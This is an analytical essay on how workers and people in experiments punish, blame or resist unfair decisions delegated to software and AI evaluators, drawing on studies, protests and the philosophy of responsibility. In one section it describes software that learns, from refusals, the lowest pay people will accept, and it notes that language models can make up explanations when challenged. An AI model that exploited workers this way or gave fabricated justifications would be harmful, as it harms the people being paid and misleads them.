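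Students were put in groups of four with 20 points to divide. One student, the dictator, could give everyone 5 points, or he could take 9, give 9 to a second player and leave two victims with 1 each. He could also let the second player choose between these two divisions. One of the victims could then spend a point to remove up to seven points from the other players. In another version, the dictator could delegate only to a die, which had a 40 percent chance of producing the unfair division.

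| Who produced the unfair division | Dictator loses | Second player loses |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after the dictator delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The dictator, when he could have used a die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A die, after the dictator delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Victims mostly punished whoever made the final choice, even though the dictator could have chosen the fair division himself. Delegating to the second player therefore earned dictators the most, 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division themselves and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When victims could punish, 56 percent of dictators delegated, compared with 17 percent when they couldn't. Over ten rounds, victims grew no harsher towards dictators who delegated, and dictators delegated more often.

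Yet when punishment was possible, delegation hardly changed how often the division was fair. The threat of punishment raised the proportion of fair divisions from 35 to 63 percent when dictators had to decide for themselves, and from 20 to 61 percent when they could delegate. The second players faced the threat when they took over the decision, and most of them chose the fair division. If blame moves from an operator to its software instead, it no longer puts pressure on anyone who could respond by deciding more fairly.

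Like an AI system, a die has nothing to lose. When the dictator delegated to a die, about a third of his punishment disappeared, but he still received the rest. That is more encouraging for punishment as an informal check on unfair treatment than the results with a human delegate.

An operator also has more control over software than a dictator has over a die. Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people assign blame according to how much each player raised the probability of the unfair result. Suppose a victim first puts the chance of an unfair division at 40 percent, and the dictator picks a delegate who is unfair half the time. The dictator has raised the probability by 10 percentage points, and the delegate raises it by another 50 by choosing the unfair division, so the dictator bears a sixth of the blame. If the dictator instead picks a delegate who is unfair 90 percent of the time,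 the dictator adds 50 points and the delegate adds 10, so the dictator bears five sixths of the blame.

This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal results or on intentions. It implies that an operator who knowingly buys a harsh evaluator should get most of the blame. But for that to happen, workers have to know that the software was harsh and that the operator knew it, and Mira has no easy way to learn either fact.

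### Hiding behind a machine

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, compared delegating to a person with delegating to an algorithm. They had 149 people at a German university solve ten puzzles and then choose whose answers would determine another participant's pay. Some chose between their own answers and another participant's, while others chose between their own and those of an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the participants did. The person whose pay was at stake could raise or lower the chooser's earnings by up to €4.

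When the answer was wrong, participants gave an average of €0.73 to people who had relied on themselves and €0.83 to people who had relied on another participant, a difference that could be due to chance. In the algorithm group, they gave €0.85 to people who had relied on themselves and €1.30 to people who had relied on the algorithm. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment.

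The evidence for this is weak. Participants on average rewarded everyone, and the worst anyone had done was cause a mistake from which they gained nothing. Feier and colleagues compared delegating with self-reliance separately in each group, which doesn't establish that a machine protects people better than a human delegate does. Those who relied on the algorithm also got somewhat more after correct answers (€2.70 compared with €2.38). This could be chance, or participants may just have approved of using it. People also weren't reliably more likely to delegate to the algorithm (56 percent) than to another participant (46 percent).

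Some companies let software recommend a rating and leave the decision to a manager. Leib and colleagues studied a similar arrangement. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity, and some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. Then 633 Americans learned what kind of advice each decision-maker had received, and could spend up to 20 of their own points to remove three times as many from the decision-maker.

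Participants spent 5.41 points on punishing selfish people who had received no advice. Advice to act selfishly reduced this by about a fifth, to 4.35 points when it came from a person and 4.33 when it came from the AI. Punishment rose to 6.21 points when the selfish person had ignored human advice to be generous, and to 6.03 when they had ignored the same advice from the AI. If workers react in the same way, they will punish a manager somewhat less for following a harsh recommendation and more for overruling a generous one.

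The punishers in this experiment were onlookers, and victims might be less forgiving. Even the heaviest average punishment removed fewer than 19 points, less than half of the 40 points a selfish person gained.

However, an AI doesn't reliably protect the person behind it. Dvorak's participants gave other players less when ChatGPT made those players' decisions, even when the players had chosen to use it.

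### Whoever is nearest

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people who take the blame for automated systems they barely control "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. Mira's shift supervisor could be one, because he is the person she says no to even though he didn't rate her. Feier and colleagues mention both Elish's idea and contrary evidence from studies in which people blamed humans less for a wrong if those humans had been monitoring an AI than if they had worked without one.

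People can blame someone who had no real power. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports an experiment in which a dictator could leave the choice to an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair options. People then punished the dictator less than if he had chosen directly, and they punished the intermediary more. But they did not punish the intermediary more when all he could do was start a random draw. People will probably blame the supervisor less if he plainly has nothing to do with the scores than if he has to sign them.

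A go-between can also make things worse for the person in charge. Garofalo and Rott found in *Shifting blame?* that people punished both the decision-maker and a spokesperson more heavily when the spokesperson announced an unfair decision, partly because of how the spokesperson worded it. A supervisor who keeps covering unfilled Saturday shifts may also eventually demand that the company fix the software. The loss would then reach someone who can change the software, but late, and only if the supervisor works out why people are refusing the shifts.

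Workers have reasons to retaliate against someone who didn't wrong them. Leib and colleagues describe a diary study in which people were less likely to confront offenders who had more power than they did. Customers are easier to target, and Claure and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which workers who felt unfairly treated sabotaged customers, even when doing so harmed their own interests. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, some people attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

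People's reactions to unfair treatment can also hurt their colleagues. Tetris players who got few turns felt less close to their partner than players with equal turns did (2.73 versus 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 7), even though the partner had no say in the allocation. It made no difference whether they thought a person or an AI had allocated the turns. Fleischman (2023), in *Tetris reveals how people respond to an unfair AI algorithm*, writes that these players found their partner less likable, but the question was about closeness. They also felt less close to the allocator, so if the lower scores reflect blame, the partner took only part of it.

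Pairs with unequal turns scored 896 points, compared with 548 for pairs with equal turns. An operator who looked only at the score would have kept the unfair allocation.

*The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (TUM School of Management, 2024) found a similar effect when an algorithm managed gig workers. About 1,000 people wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company, with either an algorithm or a person guiding and evaluating them. When later asked for tips that might help others, the people managed by the algorithm gave roughly 20 percent less advice, and their advice was worse. Their slogans were about as good as the other group's, so the company would have seen no problem in the work it was paying for, but other workers got less help.

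This doesn't seem to be misdirected revenge, because the experiment compared an algorithm with a person and didn't vary how fairly people were treated. Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, ran five studies with 3,153 people and attribute the effect to people under algorithmic management seeing others more as objects (objectification). In one of the studies, the effect appeared when the algorithm evaluated performance but not when it planned schedules, and involving a human manager did not remove it. If workers become less willing to help each other, they may also find it harder to organize a joint refusal, the only kind of refusal an operator is sure to notice.

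### Software that learns from refusals

Mira's refusal could have a more direct effect if the software learned from it, because nobody at the company would have to notice the empty shift, trace it to the scores and decide to act. People seem willing to punish in order to teach an AI, since Treiman's participants refused more unfair offers when they thought they were training one.

Teaching the AI cost participants very little, though. In the first experiment by Treiman and colleagues, they saw 24 offers and received 5 percent of their earnings from one chosen at random, so refusing $2 cost them less than half a cent on average. It's hard to know how many would have given up a $120 shift to teach it.

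Three later papers by the same researchers show how the effect works. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) confirmed it in five experiments. Participants who had trained an AI kept up their new behaviour when they returned, even after learning that their choices would no longer train one. They may have formed a habit, but the researchers didn't ask about motives, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

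In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had some participants train an AI responder that they would later make offers to. Accepting low offers would earn these participants more immediately and teach the AI to accept low offers from them. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they were acting on a sense of fairness rather than planning ahead.

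In ordinary life, most people may never realize that their choices are training an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, let participants consent to AI training and gave some of them the option to read how the training would use their choices. Most consented without reading, and they behaved like people who didn't know about the training. Those who read the information refused more unfair offers. People who choose to read may already care more about fairness, so reading may not have caused all the difference. Still, a line about data use in Mira's employment contract probably wouldn't change what she does.

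### The largest cut people accept

An AI system that raises its offers after rejections can also lower them after acceptances. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) describes simulated ultimatum games in which an early GPT model divided $100 with the same responder for five rounds. Across four versions of the game, the model lowered its next offer by an average of $0.82 to $3.68 after an acceptance and raised it by an average of $4.00 to $7.59 after a rejection.

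A rule like this settles at whatever offer produces a particular rate of refusal, whether or not that offer is fair. Suppose a system divides $10 with a stream of workers, cutting its next offer by 10 cents after each acceptance and raising it by 30 cents after each refusal. The offer settles where 25 percent of workers refuse, because three cuts then offset each raise. In the earlier invented example about deterrence, 5 percent of the first group refused $4 and 30 percent refused $3, so their offer would settle a little above $3. Only 15 percent of the second group refused even $1, so their offer would keep falling past $1. The system would therefore offer less to the more patient group, even without any information about how patient each group is.

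A system that set pay separately for each worker could even offer the least to those who never refuse, who would often be the people who can't afford to.

The argument that an AI evaluator could find the largest cut that workers leave unpunished is reasoning of this kind, with some support from simulations. The nearest evidence from real workers is the Minecraft experiment in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, where workers didn't seem to mind the rule-based AI's lower pay. This suggests that there may be room for such a cut, but the AI followed evaluation principles that people had written and did not adjust its ratings to see what workers would put up with.

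Learning can also make outcomes fairer. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes simulations of the ultimatum game in which players who learn by trial and error reach fairer divisions than players who copy whoever is earning the most. Learning is more lopsided in a workplace, because the software could learn from thousands of workers while each worker learns only from her own few ratings.

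The system could exploit people without the operator asking it to. Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine. Over 80 percent cheated when they only had to give it a goal, and fewer did when they had to spell out rules. A manager who would never write "pay Mira as little as she'll take" might be comfortable telling the software to reduce labour costs.

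## How have people resisted automated evaluators outside the laboratory?

In August 2020, students in England forced the government to abandon an automated evaluator within four days. The government had cancelled that year's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, calculated grades with a statistical formula. The formula was much simpler than today's AI systems, but it helped determine who got into university.

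### Grades that everyone saw at once

Teachers submitted an expected grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. In larger classes, the formula used the school's past results to set the number of each grade, then assigned the grades in the teachers' ranked order. A strong student could lose a top grade because earlier students at the same school had done badly. In very small classes, which are more common at private schools, students mostly received the grades their teachers had submitted.

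On results day, August 13, nearly 40 percent of grades in A-levels, the main school-leaving exams, came out lower than the teachers' grades. Students protested in several cities, and some chanted abuse at the algorithm outside the Department for Education. On August 17, ministers and Ofqual let students have their teachers' grades wherever those were higher. The head of Ofqual resigned and the department's most senior civil servant lost his job, but the education secretary stayed in office for another year.

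Protesting took most students an afternoon, and the political damage affected people who could change the grades. The unfairness was also easy to notice. Everyone got their results on the same morning, Ofqual published the share of lowered grades, and journalists quickly worked out that private schools had gained more top grades than state schools. Many students also had a good idea of what their teachers expected, whereas Mira has no second opinion to compare her score with.

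The resulting grades were more generous but not clearly more accurate. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about a quarter in 2019 to about 38 percent, and universities had to find room for thousands of extra students.

Ministers faced other pressures besides the protests. Scotland had dropped a similar formula two days before the English results came out, members of the governing party were complaining, and lawyers were preparing challenges. The case is also famous because the protesters got what they wanted, so it can't show how often people protest against an automated decision and fail.

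It also can't show whether students would have been angrier if people had lowered the same grades. A rough comparison is England in 2002, when officials raised the marks needed for some A-level grades late in the process. The regulator's chairman lost his job over the outcry, and nearly 2,000 students later got better grades. Far fewer students lost out than in 2020, but people blamed the officials in charge both times.

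### Logging off and turning down work

Some drivers and couriers who work through apps have found ways to act together. In 2019, the television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at an airport near Washington were going offline together for a minute or two, so that the apps would register a shortage of drivers and raise fares. The drivers lost almost nothing by doing this. Passengers paid more, and the companies had no particular reason to change how they set pay.

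Refusing badly paid orders is closer to rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game. By 2021, about 40,000 people had joined #DeclineNow, a Facebook group that urged DoorDash couriers to turn down any order worth less than $7. DoorDash raises its offer for orders that couriers keep refusing.

A courier who refuses a $5 order may wait unpaid for the next one. If she accepts it, she gets the $5 and still benefits when other couriers' refusals push offers up. This is the free-rider problem of the public goods game, and couriers can't fine those who accept. It is also hard to tell whether the campaign raised pay overall, because a courier who takes only the best orders will earn more per order even if the company pays no more in total.

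Platform workers have continued to strike in 2026. Labor Notes' *Mexico's Gig Workers Fight Efforts to Hollow Out Their Employee Status Win* (2026) describes a two-hour stoppage on May 15 by hundreds of drivers and couriers in Mexico City and five states. They wanted fair rates, a collective agreement and an end to unjustified "deactivations", which cut off workers' access to the app. *From Amsterdam to Toronto, Uber workers fight back* (2026), on the campaigning website socialist.ca, reports that hundreds of food couriers protested in Toronto on November 2 over low pay, long hours and dangerous conditions.

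Workers could make most of these demands of any employer, so the protests aren't good evidence of anger at software in particular. They do show that workers can hold a company responsible when software stands between them and its managers. *Dynamics of contention in the gig economy* (2023), which draws on a European survey of online freelancers, notes that workers have also protested against customers and the state.

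### Working around a rating alone

Most resistance is less visible. *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* (Cameron and Rahman, 2022) studied two large platforms, given the names RideHail and FindWork. The researchers worked on the platforms, used them as customers, and drew on more than 180 interviews. Customers on both rate workers out of five, and software turns these ratings into a score that affects which jobs workers get next.

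Workers thought the scores were vital but arbitrary. A driver might lose a star because the passenger was having a bad day. One freelancer asked why his rating had dropped. The replies looked copied and pasted, and he wondered whether a human had sent them.

Workers could resist most easily before a job began, when the customer couldn't yet rate them. Drivers cancelled on passengers who seemed rude or rushed, and accepted the penalty for cancelling. Some freelancers wouldn't start unless the client promised a perfect rating, or charged less in return for one, even though the platform could have closed their accounts for it. Once the job began, the customer had more power over them and resisting became riskier.

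This kind of resistance protects the worker but puts little pressure on the operator. The rushed passenger has to wait for another car, and future customers see less informative ratings. The platform may never find out, because workers hide what they are doing. Mira could do something similar by passing difficult callers to a colleague, which might raise her score but would not make the software fairer.

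Operators often hide their criteria to stop people from inflating their ratings, so working around a score can also make the system harder to understand. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied freelancers on a platform where both the criteria for success and changes to them were unpredictable. Their reactions depended on how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their scores had fallen, as well as on how successful they were. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, a study of Uber, similarly argues that workers differ in their motives and in their resources for fighting back.

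Acting together would put more pressure on the operator, but platform workers often have nobody to act with. Cameron and Rahman asked drivers to introduce them to other drivers, but this rarely worked because most didn't know any. *You Can’t Pick Up a Phone and Talk To Someone*, a study of Uber drivers in Australia, suggests that management by algorithm partly explains why there is so little collective dissent in this kind of work. Isolation is probably another reason, since people who drive alone all day would find it hard to organise even if a human dispatcher assigned their rides.

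### Pay that differs from worker to worker

Unfair ratings are hard to recognize when the criteria are hidden, and unfair wages are hard to recognize when pay is set individually. In Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, Veena Dubal and Wilneida Negrón describe Nicole, a health care worker who drove for Lyft on Saturdays to help pay her mortgage. At first she earned $200 a shift. Within two months her daily earnings had dropped by as much as $50, and over the following year they fell by another $50.

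Nicole responded by driving on Sundays too. If Lyft's software had lowered her pay, the company got more work from her as a result. But she couldn't tell whether it had, because more drivers or fewer passengers could also have reduced her earnings.

A driver working alone needs a lot of data to detect a cut like this. Suppose her daily earnings have a standard deviation of $40, and her average drops by $10. She would need records from roughly 120 working days before the drop and 120 after it to distinguish the cut from ordinary daily variation. If 100 drivers suffered the same cut and pooled their records, two days before and two days after would be enough, provided their good and bad days didn't coincide. If an employer announced a $10 cut to everybody, drivers would know about it without any calculation.

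Pay cuts are harder to detect by pooling data when the software also raises pay for other workers, because the average may not change. Workers then have to compare each person's pay before and after the software changes. Delivery workers for the grocery company Shipt did this in 2020, and the worker organisation Coworker.org concluded that a new pay algorithm had lowered pay for 40 percent of them. In California, a group of Uber and Lyft drivers compared the pay the apps offered each of them and found different amounts for identical work.

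Discovering such differences can divide people rather than unite them. In Dubal's earlier research, unequal pay for similar work often set Uber drivers against one another, and they wondered what they were doing wrong or what others had figured out. A driver who earns less than her friend may blame herself, whereas an English student whose grade fell in 2020 could blame the formula.

Dubal and Negrón also looked for signs that individually set pay is spreading beyond app work. They reviewed 500 companies that sell AI products for managing workers and judged 20 highly likely to enable such pay. Five of these make products for customer service, including one that focuses on call centres like Mira's. Sixteen connect their products directly to payroll or personnel systems. Most of the products don't let workers see the data or reasoning behind their pay, and few give them a way to contest it.

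The review covers only what the products can do, so it doesn't show how many employers use these features or whether pay fell at those that do.

### Refusing an AI interviewer

Job applicants can withdraw more easily than people who already depend on a platform can leave it. In a 2026 survey by Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, 38 percent of 2,950 job seekers said they had abandoned an application because it involved an AI interview. Another 12 percent said they would, according to Recruiting Headlines' *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*.

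A large field experiment suggests much less resistance. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer, or a choice between the two. Among applicants who made a choice, 78 percent chose the AI. Only 5 percent of applicants interviewed by the AI ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to it.

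Applicants rated AI and human interviews as about equally fair. They accepted 92 percent of job offers after an AI interview and 94 percent after a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. There was no sign of a delayed reaction either. In a revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that people hired after an AI interview were no less productive than those hired after a human one.

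The survey and the experiment conflict less than they seem to, because survey respondents reported whether they had ever walked away, while the experiment counted refusals in a single application. If each AI interview had an independent 5 percent chance of making someone walk away, 37 percent of people would have done so at least once after nine interviews. But the same people probably refuse repeatedly, so repeated exposure can explain only part of the gap.

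Applicants who chose the AI didn't necessarily like it. They could start an AI interview straight away instead of waiting for a recruiter, and 65 percent of those who expected AI to affect them badly at work still chose it. Both sources have ties to the industry. Jabarian later became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm that supplied the experiment's data.

More importantly, the AI only asked the questions. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire, and applicants knew this. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people react when an AI judges them.

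Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, studied resistance to automated evaluators among more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. Some applicants had to click a link to confirm that they were still interested, and others had to attend a live online interview. Most learned whether an AI or the hiring team would assess them, and then had to record answers to set questions without an interviewer. Unlike the protests and strikes, this experiment includes a matched comparison with human evaluators.

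| Next step in the application | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Click a link | 85% |
| Live online interview | 68% |
| Audio recording, assessed by people | 44% |
| Audio recording, assessed by AI | 42% |
| Video recording, assessed by people | 39% |
| Video recording, assessed by AI | 36% |

Having an AI as the judge reduced completion by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Having to make a recording had a much larger effect. The live interview is the fairest comparison because clicking a link takes no effort, but that group had only 94 people.

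In a separate survey experiment, 606 people with suitable skills rated recorded interviews as less fair than live ones (6.6 compared with 7.8 out of 10). They also guessed that the employer had invited more applicants when the interview was recorded, which would lower their own chances. Some of those who gave up therefore probably did so because they thought their chances were low, rather than in protest.

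Applicants who drop out can hurt an employer, whatever their motive. Among applicants with résumés in the top tenth, 92 percent continued when they only had to click a link, compared with 44 percent when they had to record an interview. Those who dropped out also gave up their own chance of a job.

Refusing an AI interviewer may help strong applicants at the expense of weaker ones. In the Philippine experiment, people who chose a human interviewer scored somewhat higher on the tests. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi in which employers treat this choice as information about an applicant. In the model, employers and strong applicants gain, while weaker applicants do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

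An employer can learn something from whether applicants choose an AI interview only if it gives them a choice. If the AI interview is compulsory, people who object to it drop out, and the employer can't tell them apart from those who found another job or never opened the email.

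## Can an AI system be a proper target of resentment?

When Mira resents her manager for the two, she holds his carelessness against him and expects him to see that he was wrong. Whether she can sensibly hold anything against software depends on whether it has standing, meaning that people can properly make moral demands of it and hold it to them.

Her manager has three things that an AI evaluator may lack, and each supports a different part of the informal check.

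| What software may lack | What the manager can do or lose | What relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to answer | He can understand Mira's complaint, defend the rating or admit that it was wrong | Resentment, complaints and apologies |
| Something to lose | Her refusal can cost him his Saturday | Deterrence |
| A continuing relationship or a reputation | He will need favours from her next month, and her colleagues talk about him | Goodwill, gossip and the threat of future refusals |

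Being able to answer for one's actions, having something to lose, and having a continuing relationship with others don't always go together. A toddler has plenty to lose but can't yet answer for what he does, while a swindler who leaves town tomorrow can answer for what he does but has no reputation there to protect. A chatbot that remembers its users has a continuing relationship of sorts with them, but if they leave, the company that sells it loses money and the chatbot does not.

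Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the target of resentment can answer it, but deterrence depends on someone having something to lose. Mira might therefore have no leverage over an AI evaluator that could discuss her calls intelligently, yet get good treatment under a crude formula because its operator fears losing money.

### A demand for regard

*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) starts from how much people care about others' attitudes towards them. Someone who treads on your hand while trying to help you may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent the second person far more. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes because they are reactions to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that others show us. In his account, resentment rests on a demand that others treat us with some regard.

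Resentment can fade for two different reasons. One is an excuse, such as "he didn't know" or "they left him no alternative". If Mira's manager had to give somebody a two because of a company quota, she may forgive him this rating but still regard him as someone she could resent. The other reason is that she can't make the demand of the other person at all, because he is a small child, say, or severely deluded. Philosophers now call this an exemption.

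People then tend to adopt what Strawson calls the objective attitude. They see the other person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. Strawson writes that they may fight him but "cannot quarrel with him". He was writing about human beings, but the description fits software rather well. Engineers test, retrain and replace software, and nobody thinks they have to justify this to the software first.

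In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Darwall developed the idea that blame addresses a demand to someone. A demand differs from a threat because a person who complies only out of fear of retaliation has not accepted that he ought to comply. Someone who makes a demand assumes that the other person can recognize it as a reason to act and is accountable for ignoring it, and that each of them has the authority to make claims on the other. Resentment therefore includes a request for a response, which Darwall calls an "implicit RSVP".

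Together, these ideas suggest an argument against resenting machines:

1. People who punish someone for wronging them express a demand for regard.
2. A demand makes sense only if its addressee can recognize it and respond to it.
3. Present AI systems can't do this.
4. Resentment towards an AI system therefore misfires.

### Punishment without a message

Some second-party punishment doesn't express a demand to anyone. Spiteful responders may reject a low offer without thinking the proposer did anything wrong, and some of Yamagishi's participants refused unfair offers even though the proposer would never find out.

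Punishment can also deter people who don't understand why they are being punished. A manager who thinks Mira is sulking will still hesitate to give her another undeserved two if he lost a Saturday because of the last one. An operator that loses enough money over unfilled shifts has the same reason to change its software whether its workers are angry at the company, at the software or at nobody in particular.

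Strawson accepted that people believe punishment is useful. He objected only to describing it purely as a way of controlling behaviour, because that leaves out what people mean when they say someone is guilty or deserves punishment.

The argument still holds, because its conclusion is only about resentment, not all punishment. But it doesn't follow that retaliating against an AI evaluator is pointless. Mira could refuse the Saturday shift the way she might boycott a shop, without resenting the software.

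### Demands that come too early

People also resent those who will never respond, such as a dead parent or a driver who has sped away. A defender of the argument can reply that the parent and the driver were able to recognize a demand, even if this one never reached them.

Children are a harder case because parents tell a three-year-old that he has been unkind before he fully understands what that means, and he comes to understand it partly because they keep telling him. Strawson describes this as a rehearsal that gradually turns into the real thing. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) discusses a broader version of the idea from the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who argue that blaming adults is justified because it helps them become more responsible.

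Perhaps it makes sense to make demands of an AI system that can't yet respond to them. Vallor and Vierkant think new ways of holding AI systems responsible could be justified if they led to more responsible behaviour over time. They count the people who build and run a system as part of it, so the improvement doesn't have to be in the software itself.

They also see a serious obstacle, which they call the vulnerability gap. Blame improves people because they are vulnerable to each other. A child minds when his mother is disappointed in him, and a manager may lie awake after an argument with someone he has treated badly. Software has no such feelings, so blame can't improve it in this way. The people behind it do, but the person treated unfairly often can't confront them. The engineer who decided how much call length should count never meets Mira, and the supervisor who sees her every day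 had no part in that decision.

Among humans, having something to lose is part of what makes people learn to answer for themselves, so the two are connected even though the table separates them. An engineer can improve the call-scoring software by retraining it on corrected ratings, but the retraining would work just as well if nobody had ever been angry with the software.

### Systems that give reasons and apologise

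*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) reports that most people who have considered the matter have concluded that machines can't be moral agents. This conclusion is safest for software like Mira's, which produces a score and can't receive a reply. It is less obvious for a language model that discusses its decisions.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) proposes three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. An entity must be able to judge right and wrong and act on those judgments, have access to the information it needs to do so, and control its choices. List thought AI systems of the time fell short, but he saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't meet all three conditions.

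Suppose the company lets Mira write to a language model about her rating. She explains that one of her calls ran long because the customer's husband had just died. The model replies that she is right, apologizes and raises her rating from two to four. It appears to recognize her demand and respond to it.

One way to check whether the model responds to reasons is to test it with bad arguments. Imagine that 100 workers send it good reasons for a higher rating and another 100 send equally polite but irrelevant ones. If it raises 80 ratings in the first group and 10 in the second, it is responding to reasons. If it raises 80 and 75, it is mostly responding to the fact that someone complained, though workers might still be happy with it.

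The apology is harder to assess. For Strawson, asking for forgiveness means admitting that one's attitude deserved resentment and giving up that attitude for the future. If the model keeps no record of the exchange and marks Mira down for the same kind of call next month, it has given up nothing. Engineers could fix that with a memory or further training, but it would be harder for them to establish that the model had an attitude to give up.

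The model's explanations may not be reliable either. Vallor and Vierkant point out that language models often make up reasons when someone challenges their mistakes, but that people do this too and we still hold each other responsible.

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be a proper target of resentment. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* (De Ruiter, 2026) describes several of their positions. Gregory Antill argues that people can justifiably resent an AI agent if it has attitudes, meaning principles that align its values, beliefs, goals and behaviour with one another. Dong An thinks an AI can express reactive attitudes, provided we define emotions by what they do. Fabio Tollon, by contrast, believes that AI systems are exempt from reactive attitudes, so the objective attitude towards them is appropriate.

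Daniel Tigard takes a middle position. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), he argues that there are ways to hold AI systems responsible. People already hold someone accountable when a dog bites, although the dog isn't a responsible agent, and they can insist that an AI system do better in future. But Tigard accepts that a machine can't answer for itself as a moral agent, and de Ruiter reads him as exempting AI from resentment because it can show neither good nor ill will.

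Much of the disagreement is about whether a proper target of resentment only has to act as a responsible party does, or must also have real understanding or feeling. If behaviour is enough, the claim that AI systems can't respond to demands might be true of Mira's scoring software but false of a better system bought next year. If feeling is necessary, no transcript of a conversation could settle whether an AI system is a proper target, however well the system argued.

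### Addressing the company

Mira can resent the company that used the software. Strawson's reactive attitudes, such as resentment, are responses to indifference as well as malice, and a company that cuts people's bonuses based on scores it never checks is indifferent to whether the scores are right. Under intention-based models of reciprocity, the company would also be to blame.

List thinks that a well-organised company can meet his three conditions, although it has no more feelings than a computer does and may seem an odd thing to resent. It may have an ethics committee or a compliance department that judges what the company should do, and managers who act on those judgments. He calls such organisations "conversable", a word he borrows from the philosopher Philip Pettit, which means that people can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back.

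Even if the company is responsible, people in it can be too. List suggests that individuals share responsibility for an AI system's actions if they knowingly operate it, authorize its use or design it. At Mira's company, this would include the executive who approved the software, but probably not the payroll clerk who receives the scores.

In practice, a company may be open to reasoning from its shareholders but not from its call-centre staff. If Mira's appeal gets an automatic reply, the company hasn't answered her any more than the software did, even though it has money and a reputation to lose.

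Punishing a company may also leave people dissatisfied. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer, not just their banks to pay fines.

### When nobody seems to be responsible

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. Their makers and operators can't predict what the machines will do, so it would be unfair to blame them for it. The machine can't be responsible either, so when it harms someone, nobody is responsible, even though we would have blamed a person who did the same thing.

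One reply is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine. Suppose Mira's company rates 10,000 workers a month and the software gets 3 percent of the ratings wrong. Anyone who tested the software could have expected about 300 wrong ratings a month, even though nobody could have known that Mira's would be one of them.

This doesn't prove that the company was wrong to use the software. If managers used to get 8 percent wrong, the software prevents 500 mistakes a month, and going back to managers would hurt more workers than it helped. But the company could still be to blame for giving the 300 workers who still get wrong ratings no way to have them corrected. An AI evaluator that makes thousands of similar decisions leaves much less room for a responsibility gap than a machine that does something nobody imagined, because the evaluator's operator can count the mistakes.

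List agrees that unpredictability alone doesn't absolve an operator. He still thinks responsibility gaps are possible, because even when everyone involved has been careful, the harm may be greater than their combined responsibility. He would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself, or a legal representative, is fit to be held responsible.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI systems to be moral is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking their quality. It also questions whether a group's agreement to take on liability can fill a gap unless there is already an independent case for holding that group responsible. In Mira's case, a contract can determine who compensates her but leave open who wronged her.

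Others doubt that AI has created a new problem. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap is one of two older problems. Either many people each contributed a little to the harm, or a group acted and we have to decide whether groups can be responsible.

The debate is also confusing because, as *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* notes, some philosophers are asking who deserves punishment and others are asking who owes an explanation. The answers may differ. If the company tested its software carefully and Mira's two was a rare mistake, perhaps nobody deserves to be punished, but the company still owes her an explanation of how it happened.

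Danaher is concerned with punishment. Compensation is easier to arrange, since the law can make a company or an insurance fund pay even when nobody was at fault. Mira could get her $200 back this way. But people who have been harmed also look for a culprit who deserves to suffer, and Danaher thinks that neither a highly autonomous robot nor its makers will usually fit that description. He says there is a retribution gap when people want to punish someone but nobody deserves the blame.

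Danaher argues that people still want a culprit when nobody is guilty, and that they may punish someone who doesn't deserve it to satisfy that desire, or lose faith in the law. This is his reply to those who believe in punishing only the guilty, who might see no problem as long as no guilty person escapes punishment. He has injuries and deaths in mind, and a low rating is unlikely to have such dramatic effects. But Mira's shift supervisor could still be punished without deserving it.

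One proposal for closing the gap is to treat the heads of technology companies like military commanders, who answer for what their troops do. Danaher thinks this might work but warns that it can also produce scapegoats. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal had the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes.

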